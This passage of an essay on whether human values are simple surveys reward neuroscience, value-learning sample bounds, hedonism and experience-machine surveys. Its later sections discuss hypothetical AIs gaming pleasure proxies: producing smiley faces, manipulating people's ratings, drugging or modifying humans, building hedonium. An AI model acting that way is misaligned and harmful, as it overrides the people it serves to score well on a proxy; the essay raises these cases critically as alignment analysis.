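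The model therefore has a simple scale, a fairly long rule and contents that depend on experience. It assumes that brains put whole options on one scale, which is disputed, and the recordings from monkeys haven't settled the question.

### How long is the list of drives?

Byrnes locates most of the inborn drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Book review*, his essay on Gareth Leng's book about the hypothalamus, he compares what these regions do to the "business logic" of tax software, the code that handles particular forms in particular states. For an animal, one such rule might be that if it is close to starving, its sex drive should fall, and its tolerance of pain and its reward for eating should rise. He guesses, with little confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode for the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines. A working version could be much longer, because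 pseudocode is only an informal outline of a program. For example, the single line "Increase the reward for eating" leaves out how the brain recognises that it is eating.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers some physical evidence that the list of inborn values is long. Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by their active genes, show that the cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep areas contain the most types. Chen and Macosko propose that the cortex grows by copying a few general-purpose designs, as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more of the same units, while the deep areas need a special circuit for each inborn job. They describe the result as a high-dimensional reward function. Some of the circuits fit that description well. Stimulating particular groups of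 cells in rodents produces thirst, itching, nausea or something like loneliness.

However, many of the cell types may have little to do with what people value. Chen and Macosko's example of a complicated inborn job is swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to act in sequence without letting food into the airway. A count of cell types includes those that control jobs like this as well as those behind the drives. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain, so their paper applies his theory to new data and isn't independent support for it.

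### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, looks for human values in the learned value function rather than the inborn reward function. He defines values as concepts that summarise situations in which people have received rewards, which leads people to value those situations for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of the value function as affect, the good or bad feeling that a concept carries.

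Sotala's argument starts from the fact that no learner can store a separate value for every situation, so it has to group situations that lead to similar rewards. DeepMind's Atari-playing program did this in 2015. When it played *Space Invaders*, its internal representations were similar for some screens that looked different but were equally promising, and different for some lookalike screens that weren't equally promising. Sotala thinks human concepts form in a similar way. Feelings also spread to related situations, as learned values should. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then become anxious whenever a friend might suggest one.

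This definition helps explain how people extend old values to new circumstances, which a bare list of preferences does not. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above the land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. Following only the listed preference "landowners control the air above them" would have let landowners block flights over their land. According to Sotala, we need to know why people valued the old rule to see that landowners lost little under the new one.

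The definition has a gap, though, because the mathematics doesn't explain why people would value something "for its own sake". In reinforcement learning, a place near food is valuable only because it predicts food. If the feeder stays empty, the place's value gradually falls to zero. Many human values don't fade like this. A widower may tend his wife's garden for 20 years without expecting anything from it. Perhaps the gardening is still rewarding in itself, or perhaps some values become fixed and stop depending on reward. Sotala also concentrates on things people 'like' because he has the intuition that they matter more than things people only 'want', but he calls this choice preliminary.

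Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a larger role. He thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn from what others say, much as a language model learns from text. People constantly talk about fairness and honesty, so children acquire clear concepts of them, and praise and blame then attach reward to those concepts. People who are well fed and safe receive few strong inborn rewards, and tend to do what they have learned someone in their position should do. Millidge also proposes that the cortex can send signals back to the reward system and so partly train itself, which would let values develop far from any inborn drive. He describes the account as speculative and probably wrong in many details.

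Millidge and Byrnes disagree about how tightly inborn drives constrain learned values, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. A well-fed person still wants company and respect. If those wishes are inborn, they could explain why praise motivates people at all, even though culture determines what people praise. Both accounts imply that most of the detail in an adult's values comes from outside the genome.

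### More than one kind of reward

The formula for future reward assumes that each outcome has a fixed reward, which doesn't fit the rats that 'liked' very salty water only when they were short of salt. Sotala cites an experiment in which such rats began to 'want' the salt before they had ever tasted it while short of salt. A learner that stored one value for the place where the salty water appears, such as −0.81, would have to taste the water again to discover that the reward had changed.

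In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a model called homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward for an outcome is how much closer it brings the body to its ideal state. Suppose an animal is short of four units of water and three of food. Its straight-line distance from the ideal is √(4² + 3²), or 5. A drink of four units reduces the distance to 3, so the reward is 2. If the animal is hungry but not thirsty, the same drink gives it too much water and increases the distance from 3 to 5, for a reward of −2. In one of their simulations, an agent learned, as rats do, to warm itself in response to a cue that alcohol was about to cool its body.

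This model does without fixed rewards, but it still ends with one number, because hunger and thirst both contribute to a single distance. Millidge, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues go further with what they call reward bases. Their simulated animal learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them up only when it chooses:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Each weight w reflects the body's current need. The place with salty water might have a salt value of 0.81, which counts negatively while the animal has enough salt. When the animal runs short of salt, the weight changes sign and the place becomes attractive at once. The simulations reproduced this immediate switch. The researchers also reanalysed recordings from one monkey and found that some dopamine neurons responded more to cues for food and others more to cues for drinks. The model predicts this difference, but data from one monkey are only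 weak evidence for it.

With reward bases, learning uses several separate signals, and a single scale appears only during choice. This reverses Sripada's account, in which the common currency is always present during learning but not always during choice. Evidence for several reward signals therefore wouldn't rule out a common scale, but it would make the inborn rule longer, because the rule would have to specify each kind of reward and how its weight depends on the state of the body.

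### The narrow-channel argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values must be fairly simple in one respect. It accepts the view, held by most people who worry that human values are complex, that complexity makes values harder for an AI to learn. According to the essay, AIs can hope to learn human values only because evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. The essay adds that narrow channels lose information, which could explain why human values are inconsistent.

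The calculation behind this comes from Abbeel and Ng, who studied how a program could learn a task by watching an expert. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has hit another car. The program will do nearly as well as the expert if it sees m demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

In this formula, ε is the shortfall we are willing to accept and δ is the chance of a larger one. The essay sets them to 0.1 and 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten features require about 120 million demonstrations and a thousand features require about 21 billion. The essay concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion demonstrations.

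The arithmetic is right, but the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and the essay treats it as the number required. In practice, Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer. Their program learned several styles of simulated driving from a single two-minute demonstration of each. For the 15 features it used, the formula gives nearly two million demonstrations, even with a discount of 0.9, which makes the task easier. The comparison is rough because Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to measure the driving against and judged it by eye.

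A better proof also removes most of the difference between the number of demonstrations needed for simple and complex values. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire derived a bound that depends on the number of features only through a logarithm. With the essay's other settings unchanged, going from ten features to a thousand raises the number of demonstrations from roughly 110 million to 190 million. Syed and Schapire believe the improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

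To show that complex values are unlearnable, the essay would need a lower bound on the number of demonstrations needed to learn them. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives such a bound for a related problem. That bound grows with the number of situations the learner might face, not the number of features in the reward, so it doesn't show that having many values makes learning hard.

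The assumption that the features are known matters even more. If an AI already had concepts of friendship, honesty and eight other such things, learning how much weight people give to each might be easy, but most of the complexity of human values could be in the concepts themselves. A commenter on the essay makes this point about language models, in which a single direction in the network's internal activity can track how good or evil something seems. The commenter says the network probably also has a direction for "elephant", but you couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number.

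The essay also proposes a test in which someone repeatedly chooses between two options. If values have about ten dimensions, answers beyond the first 150 or so should do little to improve predictions of that person's other choices. The test is worth trying, but it would mainly measure how people differ. Nearly everybody prefers a healthy child to a sick one, so asking about this would reveal almost nothing about an individual, but a machine with no prior knowledge of human values would still need the information.

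### How much fits in a genome

The genome sets a firmer limit on what can be inborn. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because it can be one of four. The total is 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes, for the whole body plan, including the brain.

In *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the genome's small size to estimate how complex human values are. By one listener's summary, whatever people don't learn from their surroundings can't be more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a crude face detector.

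But 775 megabytes is a high upper limit, equivalent to about 250,000 pages of text. If only a thousandth of the genome specified what people find rewarding, that would still fill 250 pages, far more than the single page of code that programmers write and check in Arbital's hypothetical. The inborn rule may well be much shorter, but we can't tell that from the size of the genome. Arguments for a very short rule have to rely on what the relevant genes do, as Byrnes tries to do with his guess about the hypothalamus.

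It's also hard to say which genes belong to the rule. Another commenter on Wentworth's talk objects to leaving out genes just because they build something other than the brain. Thyroid disorders change people's moods, and people who felt no pain, or went through adolescence in two days, would probably have different values. The genome also needs a cell and a womb to be expressed, just as a short program needs a computer that can run its language.

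### Rebuilding values from a short rule

Even if the inborn rule is short, human values may still be complex. Wentworth accepts that they are, but he distinguishes them from their generators, the inborn machinery that produces values from experience. He thinks that if researchers worked out the generators, built them into an AI and gave it experiences like a human's, it should arrive at human values, differing only as much as people who grow up in similar places ordinarily do.

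In that case, a complete description of someone's values would need only the inborn rule, the learning procedure and the person's history. The history could easily be the longest part. Twenty years of waking life, at 16 hours a day, is about 420 million seconds. Recording one byte per second would take about 420 megabytes, more than half as much data as the genome holds.

Most of that record probably doesn't matter. Children who grow up on neighbouring streets see different things every day and still tend to share many values. A description of human values could leave out most of the details if a wide range of childhoods produces nearly the same values, but it would have to keep them if small differences in childhood produce very different values.

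Byrnes suspects that two people could end up with importantly different values after careful reflection, partly because of their life histories and partly because their inborn drives differ in strength. When someone reflects on their values, they may come to like a new way of thinking, and this changes how they judge the next question. The order of reflection can therefore affect the result, unlike in mathematics, where axioms fix what follows from them whatever order people prove things in. A commenter on Wentworth's talk raises a similar worry about whole societies, since Stone Age people had much the same genes as people today but presumably different values. Neither measures how far values would diverge.

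Language models suggest a rough upper limit on the size of the contents of human value. One commenter on the narrow-channel essay points out that a model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up eight gigabytes and contains a decent approximation of what people mean by goodness, along with everything else it has learned. The part for goodness must be smaller than that, though nobody has measured how much smaller. It could be a tiny fraction of the model and still be far too long to write by hand.

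A short generator would therefore be useful to people who want an AI to learn human values, but it wouldn't give them a short goal, because they would still have to supply a human upbringing or an equivalent. The instruction "raise it like a child" is short only because parents, schools and other children already exist.

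## Whether a shared scale makes human values simple

Johnson and Yudkowsky could agree on every result from brain research and still disagree about whether human values are simple, because each conclusion also needs a premise that those results don't supply. Writing out each argument in steps makes that premise easier to find.

### From one scale to one value

Someone who wants to support the unity-of-value thesis with evidence of a common currency needs an argument like this:

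1. When people choose, their brains compare all the options on a single scale.
2. That scale is valence, so an option's place on it is how pleasant or unpleasant it seems.
3. If people compare things on a single scale, they value them all for a single reason.
4. So people value everything for its pleasantness.
5. If people value everything for a single reason, nothing else makes anything valuable.
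6. So all valuable things are forms of pleasantness.

Researchers still dispute whether brains put every option on one scale, and whether such a scale would measure pleasure. Some behaviour clearly doesn't need a shared scale. Spurrett gives the example of giant sea slugs, which eat almost any animal matter they run into, including the eggs of other sea slugs. When they lay their own eggs, they release a hormone that stops their mouths from moving, so they avoid eating those eggs without having to compare options. Spurrett also argues that at most one of the rival proposals about what the brain's scale measures can be right, and mentions mountaineers, who choose a good deal of pain, as a difficulty for the proposal that it measures pleasure.

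The inference from a single scale of value to a single reason for valuing things needs the most support. Suppose a committee scores grant applications out of ten and funds a history of the Silk Road, which got nine, ahead of a cancer trial, which got eight. The committee compared them on one scale, but nobody would conclude that it cares only about high scores, because it liked the history for its originality and the trial for the lives it might save.

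A hedonist can answer that pleasantness is more than a score, because people want it for its own sake. Many people do, but finding the scale in the brain doesn't show whether they want anything else for its own sake. Even if people wanted only pleasantness, it would take a moral argument to show that nothing else was worth wanting.

### From constructed emotions to complexity

The argument for the other side also has a weak step:

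1. Brains build emotions from general ingredients, including concepts that people learn.
2. What people come to value depends heavily on their emotions.
3. So what people value varies greatly with learning and culture.
4. No short rule generates all this variety.
5. So human values have no short description.

Constructionists have good evidence that emotions vary, but their experiments on faces, heart rates and brain scans don't test whether a short rule produces the variety. Carruthers gives an example of how a short rule might do so. People are born disliking nausea, and they come to dislike foods that seem to have caused it, so someone who wakes up vomiting after a chicken salad may be unable to eat chicken for weeks. The same rule would put another person off oysters, so a complete list of human food aversions would be very long even though the rule explains most of them.

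To refute the idea that a short rule explains people's values, constructionists would have to show that the rule is long, or that the rule and a person's history together don't determine what that person values. The rule may well be long, because a brain needs a lot of machinery to recognise even one inborn reward, such as other people's admiration. But this argument is about inborn drives, and it would hold equally well if emotions weren't constructed.

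Yudkowsky doesn't need such a strong conclusion, because a short rule that works only with a human upbringing wouldn't be a short goal for an AI.

### Do people act only for pleasure?

Someone who finds a beehive has to decide whether the honey is worth the stings. To weigh the sweetness against the pain, the brain needs a common measure, and the obvious candidate is how good or bad each would feel. In a summary of his book *Human Motives*, Carruthers (2024) describes a new kind of hedonist who thinks all decisions work like this and concludes that genuine altruism is impossible. On this view, people who save a stranger's life do it because they expect to feel good afterwards, or because they would feel bad if they stood by.

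In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers (2018) accepts much of the science behind this view and argues that valence is a single natural kind that seems to play a fundamental role in motivating all intentional action. He cites experiments in which the painkiller Tylenol dulled physical pain, social suffering and pleasure, and others in which expectations strengthened or weakened both pain and pleasure. Moderate pain can feel pleasant to someone who expected worse. Pleasure and pain therefore probably share some mechanisms, although a drug that dulls both might make people feel everything less strongly.

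But Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, rejects the hedonist's conclusion because he thinks pleasure represents things as good. He argues that when people imagine an action, the pleasure or displeasure they feel becomes part of how they represent it. They don't also have to predict that they will feel good later. Someone who runs from a bear they see is fleeing the bear, not the visual experience of it. Likewise, someone who saves a life can act because the rescue seems good, even though a feeling of pleasure makes it seem good.

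In *Beyond good and bad* (2020), Luca Barlassina, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, argues instead that valence is a command to get more or less of an experience. If valence lay behind every decision, this view would make the hedonist right. In one of Barlassina's examples, a general and a saint both feel proud when crowds applaud them. Both see their achievements as good, but the general enjoys his pride while the saint is mortified by his. Carruthers replies that the saint also judges that a servant of God shouldn't be proud, and that this judgement is what feels bad.

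Carruthers's own counterexample is that people can't help looking at a gruesome accident, though a command to have "less of this!" should make them look away. Barlassina could reply that they are also curious, and that curiosity carries its own command to keep looking. Neither example settles the matter. Both philosophers think all emotions, moods and desires share a single kind of valence, yet they draw different conclusions about what people want, so even an undisputed common scale wouldn't prove that people want only pleasure.

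Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, shows how pleasure could sustain all our ultimate desires without being what we desire. According to what he calls inferential hedonism, people ultimately want only pleasure, and they want other things because they believe those things will bring it. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can ultimately want anything, but a desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure. A monk who never has sex may still want it all his life because the pleasure of imagining it sustains the desire. Similarly, a mother could want her daughter to flourish for the daughter's own sake, even if the desire lasts only because she enjoys seeing or imagining her daughter flourish.

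Garson rejects inferential hedonism partly because of Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's argument about parents. Evolution could have produced parents who ultimately want their children to do well, or parents who ultimately want only pleasure but enjoy looking after children. Sober and Wilson argue that the first kind would take better care of their children without needing more energy.

If reinforcement hedonism is true, our deepest desires have a common cause but need not share an object, so we could understand the cause completely without knowing what anybody wants. The theory may also be wrong. Garson says it would be threatened if pleasure and reinforcement were separate effects of something else, such as dopamine. Experiments on 'wanting' without 'liking' already suggest that animals can keep pursuing something without pleasure sustaining the pursuit.

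### Values built from valence

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks Carruthers has the explanation backwards. Worley (2019), in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, objects that Carruthers explains something simple, valence, in terms of something more complicated, value. Worley proposes instead that the brain contains many control systems, each of which keeps something in balance and sends out valence signals. What people call their values is the experience of combining these signals. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

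U(x) = A(v₁(x), v₂(x), …, vₙ(x))

Here x is a state of the world as the person perceives it, each v is the valence that one system produces in response, and A combines the valences into a single number. The person prefers whichever state gets the higher number, and an AI is aligned with that person if it ranks states in the same order. Worley likes this approach because valence is in theory observable, so neuroscientists could help discover what people value.

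Worley presents the model as a work in progress that depends on future neuroscience. The model describes someone's values at a single moment, and it assumes that people can rank every possible state of the world, although no brain has time to do this.

The formula is short, but it doesn't make human values simple. The functions v₁ to vₙ have to give the right response to a broken promise, a forged painting and a child's laugh, and the formula doesn't specify how. Yudkowsky could accept Worley's formula and say that all the complexity is in the functions.

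One commenter agreed with Worley that the brain plausibly computes a single currency and uses it to rate most decisions and predictions, but denied that people mean this currency when they talk about their values. The commenter argued that words such as "value", "taste" and "intention" describe patterns in what whole people do, and that an AI would have to learn about those patterns. Worley replied that the patterns matter but that we also need to know how neurons produce them.

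The commenter seems to be right about what the word means. A chess program may score every position and choose the move with the best score, but an opponent can't tell from a score of 1.3 whether the program tends to attack early. People also distinguish their values from what appeals to them. Someone on a diet may find the thought of cake very pleasant without counting cake among their values.

### Evidence that people want more than pleasure

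Luke Muehlhauser, another writer on AI safety, drew the opposite lesson from the same research in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011). He asks people whether they would let scientists connect them to a machine that gave them maximal pleasure for the rest of a very long life, then send them into deep space where nobody could interfere. Most refuse. Because people can misjudge their own desires, he also cites evidence for 'wanting' without 'liking'. For example, when drugs raise people's dopamine, the size of the increase correlates with how much they want more of the drug but not with how much they like it.

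Muehlhauser suggests that people confuse 'liking' with 'wanting' because the same neurons can carry both signals. Researchers have recorded single cells in the ventral pallidum that respond to 'liking', 'wanting' and learning at different moments. He concludes that people don't act for pleasure alone and that programming an AI to maximise pleasure wouldn't make it safe.

Even if he is right that pleasure isn't the only motive, that doesn't show people have many motives. One of his readers suggested a machine that stimulated 'wanting' as well as 'liking'. Adding a second brain system to a theory of motivation doesn't establish that people value everything on Frankena's long list of goods, and 'wanting' might be another single scale.

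A hedonist can also say that people who 'want' something without 'liking' it still expect to enjoy it. Garson thinks that to refute inferential hedonism, researchers would have to find a person who strongly desires something while expecting no pleasure from it. Berridge told him there didn't seem to be any well-documented case. Some Parkinson's patients come close. They compulsively take more of the drug L-dopa although they don't greatly enjoy it, and they may know this, but they may still expect a little pleasure from it.

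Other readers of Muehlhauser's essay replied on ethical grounds, asking why anyone should care about something that brings no happiness just because their genes make them want it. A smoker who hates smoking would probably agree that the craving isn't worth satisfying. But people don't disown every desire that conflicts with their happiness. A man who wants to know what his grandfather did in the war may expect the answer to upset him and still think he is right to want to know.

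### Surveys about experience machines

Muehlhauser adapted his machine from one the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. Nozick's machine gives people whatever experiences they want while they float in a tank, believing everything is real. For decades, most philosophers thought that people's refusal to enter it refuted hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it.

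In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 students, and 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. But many did so for reasons that don't bear on the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who chose reality ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality resisted the scenario or added to it, as did 39 per cent of the other people who chose reality.

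In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked small groups of students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. 87 per cent preferred to stay if their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did if they would be a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people favour whatever life they already have. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that people may also be avoiding risk. However, the students might also have wanted to keep the relationships they had formed inside the machine. Experiments by Basil Smith suggest that this made the preference for the existing life look stronger than it was.

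Weijers tried to remove this preference by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Of 77 students, 55 per cent thought the machine would be best for Boris. But nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine, so someone could value reality and still think he should give it up for so much extra pleasure.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The encyclopedia's criticism of this study is that people couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. This is a flaw, but people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and only one of the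 73 wrote that the choice didn't matter.

A more serious difficulty, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) identify in *Freebie Problem*, is that when both lives are equally happy, people give up no happiness by choosing reality, so anyone who suspects that reality might matter even slightly has a reason to choose it. Rowland's result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much. Rowland thinks many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight, which would explain why far more of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

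People's willingness to accept artificial pleasure also depends on how it is delivered. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) reported that 29 per cent of people would accept the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. People who take the pill still perceive the real world, so they give up less than people in the machine. They may also find a pill less frightening.

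These studies are about what is good for Boris or for the person choosing, which is narrower than what people value. Some participants refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others. Philosophers count these refusals as failures to follow the instructions, but the refusals are some of the most relevant evidence in the surveys on whether people want anything besides their own pleasure.

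### Choosing against happiness

In 2012, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones published surveys on more ordinary choices. About 2,700 Americans read descriptions of two options and said which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only six.

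On average, people said they would choose the option they expected to be better for their happiness or satisfaction 83 per cent of the time. The exceptions followed a pattern, with people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helping to predict their stated choices even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

These choices were hypothetical, but the same four economists found something similar with real ones. In 2014, they reported on 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, in a process that would decide where they went. The students also said how happy and how satisfied with their lives they expected to be at each hospital. Their rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between prestige and other features than their expected happiness did.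 Expected life satisfaction matched the rankings better than expected happiness did.

In another study that year, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot asked about 4,600 people to choose between combinations of many goods. Happiness and life satisfaction mattered a lot, but so did family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values.

A hedonist can point out that people's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happy in 83 per cent of cases, which is a high level of agreement. However, some agreement would occur even if people never chose for the sake of happiness, because they are often happy to get something they wanted for other reasons. The hedonist can't explain the remaining cases by saying that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, because in those cases people chose against their own predictions.

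A better reply is that the survey questions missed some pleasures. Perhaps a sense of purpose feels good in a way that people don't call happiness. But a hedonist who says this about every mismatch needs a way to measure pleasure that doesn't depend on what people choose.

### Explaining intuitions away

Hedonists can accept that people value reality and friendship for their own sake but argue that these intuitions aren't trustworthy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein thinks the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the experience machine. Evolution could also have given us a preference for reality. One of Muehlhauser's readers speculated that once people could imagine things vividly, they needed protection against losing themselves in pleasant daydreams. If so, we would prefer real successes to imaginary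 ones whether or not reality had any value in itself.

Explaining where a desire came from is not enough to support Silverstein's argument. A child may learn arithmetic because a teacher hands out sweets, but the sums are still correct. The encyclopedia also points out that people who refuse the experience machine seem to be turning down pleasure, so the hedonist must rely on an unconscious desire that nobody has demonstrated. The evolutionary argument is stronger because it implies that we would have the intuition against the machine even if that intuition were false.

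But the evolutionary argument also casts doubt on the value of pleasure. In Carruthers's account, pleasure guides decisions as it does because it carries information about what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Animals that enjoyed starving would have left few descendants. We would therefore be drawn to pleasure, just as we would be drawn to reality, whether or not it was worth having. A hedonist who uses evolution to dismiss every other value has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to pleasure.

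Some hedonists, including the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, answer that we know pleasure is good from experiencing it, without relying on moral intuitions. This works only if pleasure is a quality of experience that is good in itself. If Carruthers is right, the pleasure of eating a ripe strawberry tells us only that the strawberry seems good. If Barlassina is right, the pleasure is a command to continue, which isn't evidence that we should. It is easier to believe that pain is a quality of experience that is bad in itself, since people in agony rarely doubt that it is bad.

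## Felt pleasure as the goal of an AI system

Even if pleasantness is what matters, someone still has to specify what an AI should look for. An early proposal started with smiles and cheerful voices, the easiest signs of pleasure to observe.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that fixed laws for robots would fail because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine would look for loopholes. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed instead giving machines the emotion of unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their reward signal. The powerful machines could also learn to predict people's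 future happiness, health and wealth, and use the predictions as rewards.

Hibbard warned against reducing happiness to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, because that would raise the average. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and attends to whichever one needs her. He didn't explain how to turn this model into a reward.

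Yudkowsky objected that the AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he adds that even simple neural networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human faces.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answers that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding which of them should count as a smile is a different problem. He tells a story, which he admits may not be true, about a neural network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified every photograph the researchers had held back, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Any set of examples fits a huge number of concepts. Photographs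 of smiling and frowning people don't settle whether a molecular smiley face counts, because nobody had to consider one when labelling them.

Hibbard was right about recognition, since current AI systems can easily distinguish a smiley face from a happy person. But an AI that maximises a recogniser's score will search for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything its makers tested. Yudkowsky adds that a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't help, because the AI could wire real faces into permanent smiles and copy them. Yudkowsky had also pointed out, in a message that Hibbard (2003) answered, that a euphoria drug would satisfy the goal.

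By 2008, Hibbard wanted the AI to value people's long-term life satisfaction, which is a much better target than smiles. But he acknowledges in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) that such an AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. For example, it could satisfy a woman who longs to cure a disease either by helping her cure it or by making her content to watch television. He considers the smiley-face argument moot now that he has admitted this error. His own objection is stronger than Yudkowsky's because it applies even if the AI recognises satisfaction perfectly.

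### Choosing something in the brain to maximise

A programmer might try to avoid these problems by basing the AI's goal on brain activity rather than facial expressions. The programmer would then have to choose between several quantities that usually, but not always, rise together.

'Wanting' would be a terrible goal for an AI. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus had a lot of it, and she sometimes begged her relatives to keep the device away. An AI that maximised 'wanting' would try to put everyone in the same state.

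'Liking' sounds like a better goal, but the result would depend on how it was defined. If the AI counted facial reactions to sweetness, it could use animals with only a hindbrain and midbrain, because rats with only those parts still lick at sugar. If it counted opioid activity in the hedonic hotspots, it might grow hotspot tissue in tanks and bathe it in drugs. That tissue might not produce even an unconscious reaction, because hotspots seem to amplify a pleasure that something else has started. Since 'liking' can occur without conscious pleasure, the AI could also create an enormous amount of it that nobody felt.

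Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) have a less obvious flaw as a goal for an AI. Offer value cells adjust to the range of rewards available, so a modest treat can produce as strong a response as a large one if it's the best option. An AI that maximised their firing could do so with less effort by making sure that people were only ever offered modest treats. It would also give no weight to people who have lost their OFC, although they seem to keep most of their pleasures.

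Self-reports are closer to what a hedonist cares about, but they're easy to manipulate. The AI could get high ratings by rewarding or frightening people. Ratings can also miss changes in pleasure, as they may have when naltrexone dulled people's smiles. In 2004, Hibbard proposed that people's agreement should help define happiness for the AI. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

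The programmer could ask for all these quantities to rise together. That would rule out the thalamic electrode, but the AI would need to know how to trade them off when they conflict, and each extra condition would make the target longer. The target would also apply only to brains like ours.

This last limitation matters to hedonists who think the best future would contain as much pleasure as possible, whoever feels it. An AI that pursued this goal literally would rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, a hypothetical substance sometimes called hedonium. It would have no reason to keep human beings, and it would repeat any mistake in its definition of pleasure across the universe. Yudkowsky imagines an AI encountering "a tiny little agent with a happiness counter set to a googolplex". A program can store a very large number under the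 name "happiness" without feeling anything, so a hedonist needs a definition of pleasure that excludes such counters.

### The symmetry theory of valence

Johnson thinks such a definition exists but that neuroscientists are looking for it at the wrong level. He argues that anything that passes through a human brain will look complicated, even if it starts out simple. He compares this to the study of electricity before Michael Faraday, when people knew many rules of thumb but had no theory to unite them.

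One critic compared the search for valence to a search for "pesticide regulation" in the United States. The federal environmental agency does much of this regulation, but other agencies and states also regulate pesticides, as do schools and golf courses when they decide what to spray. Nobody expects these activities to share a simple essence. Complicated findings can't show whether valence is more like electricity or pesticide regulation, so Johnson needs a theory that makes successful predictions.

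In *Principia Qualia*, Johnson (2016) offers an account of what makes an experience pleasant, based on three principles. First, for every conscious experience there is a mathematical object whose structure matches the experience exactly. Second, these objects have a rich structure, probably including a geometry. Third, some experiences really feel better than others, so it should be possible to measure how good each one feels. He then argues that pleasantness belongs to an experience as a whole and seems simple, so it should correspond to a simple property of the whole object. He proposes that this property is symmetry, with more symmetrical objects corresponding to more pleasant experiences.

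A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. A square has eight: four rotations, counting the one that doesn't move it, and four reflections. A rectangle that isn't square has four, and a triangle with three unequal sides has only the one that doesn't move it. Johnson's favourite evidence comes from music. Babies of two and four months already find harmonious sounds more pleasant than dissonant ones, and hearing two favourite songs at once is worse than hearing either alone. He suspects that people's taste for harmony evolved by making use of a law about experience.

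The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which Johnson co-founded, presents the theory as a law of nature for all conscious systems. In the notation of QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, a function C turns a set of brain measurements D into a mathematical object S:

S = C(D)

The valence of the experience corresponds to the symmetry of S. But nobody knows what C is, and the choice can greatly change the symmetry. Suppose four numbers describe an experience, and all four are 5. Swapping any two changes nothing, so the list is very symmetrical. Another researcher might multiply the numbers by 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, which gives 5, 10, 15 and 20. This list contains the same information, since anybody who knows the rule can recover the original numbers, but swapping any two numbers now changes the list.

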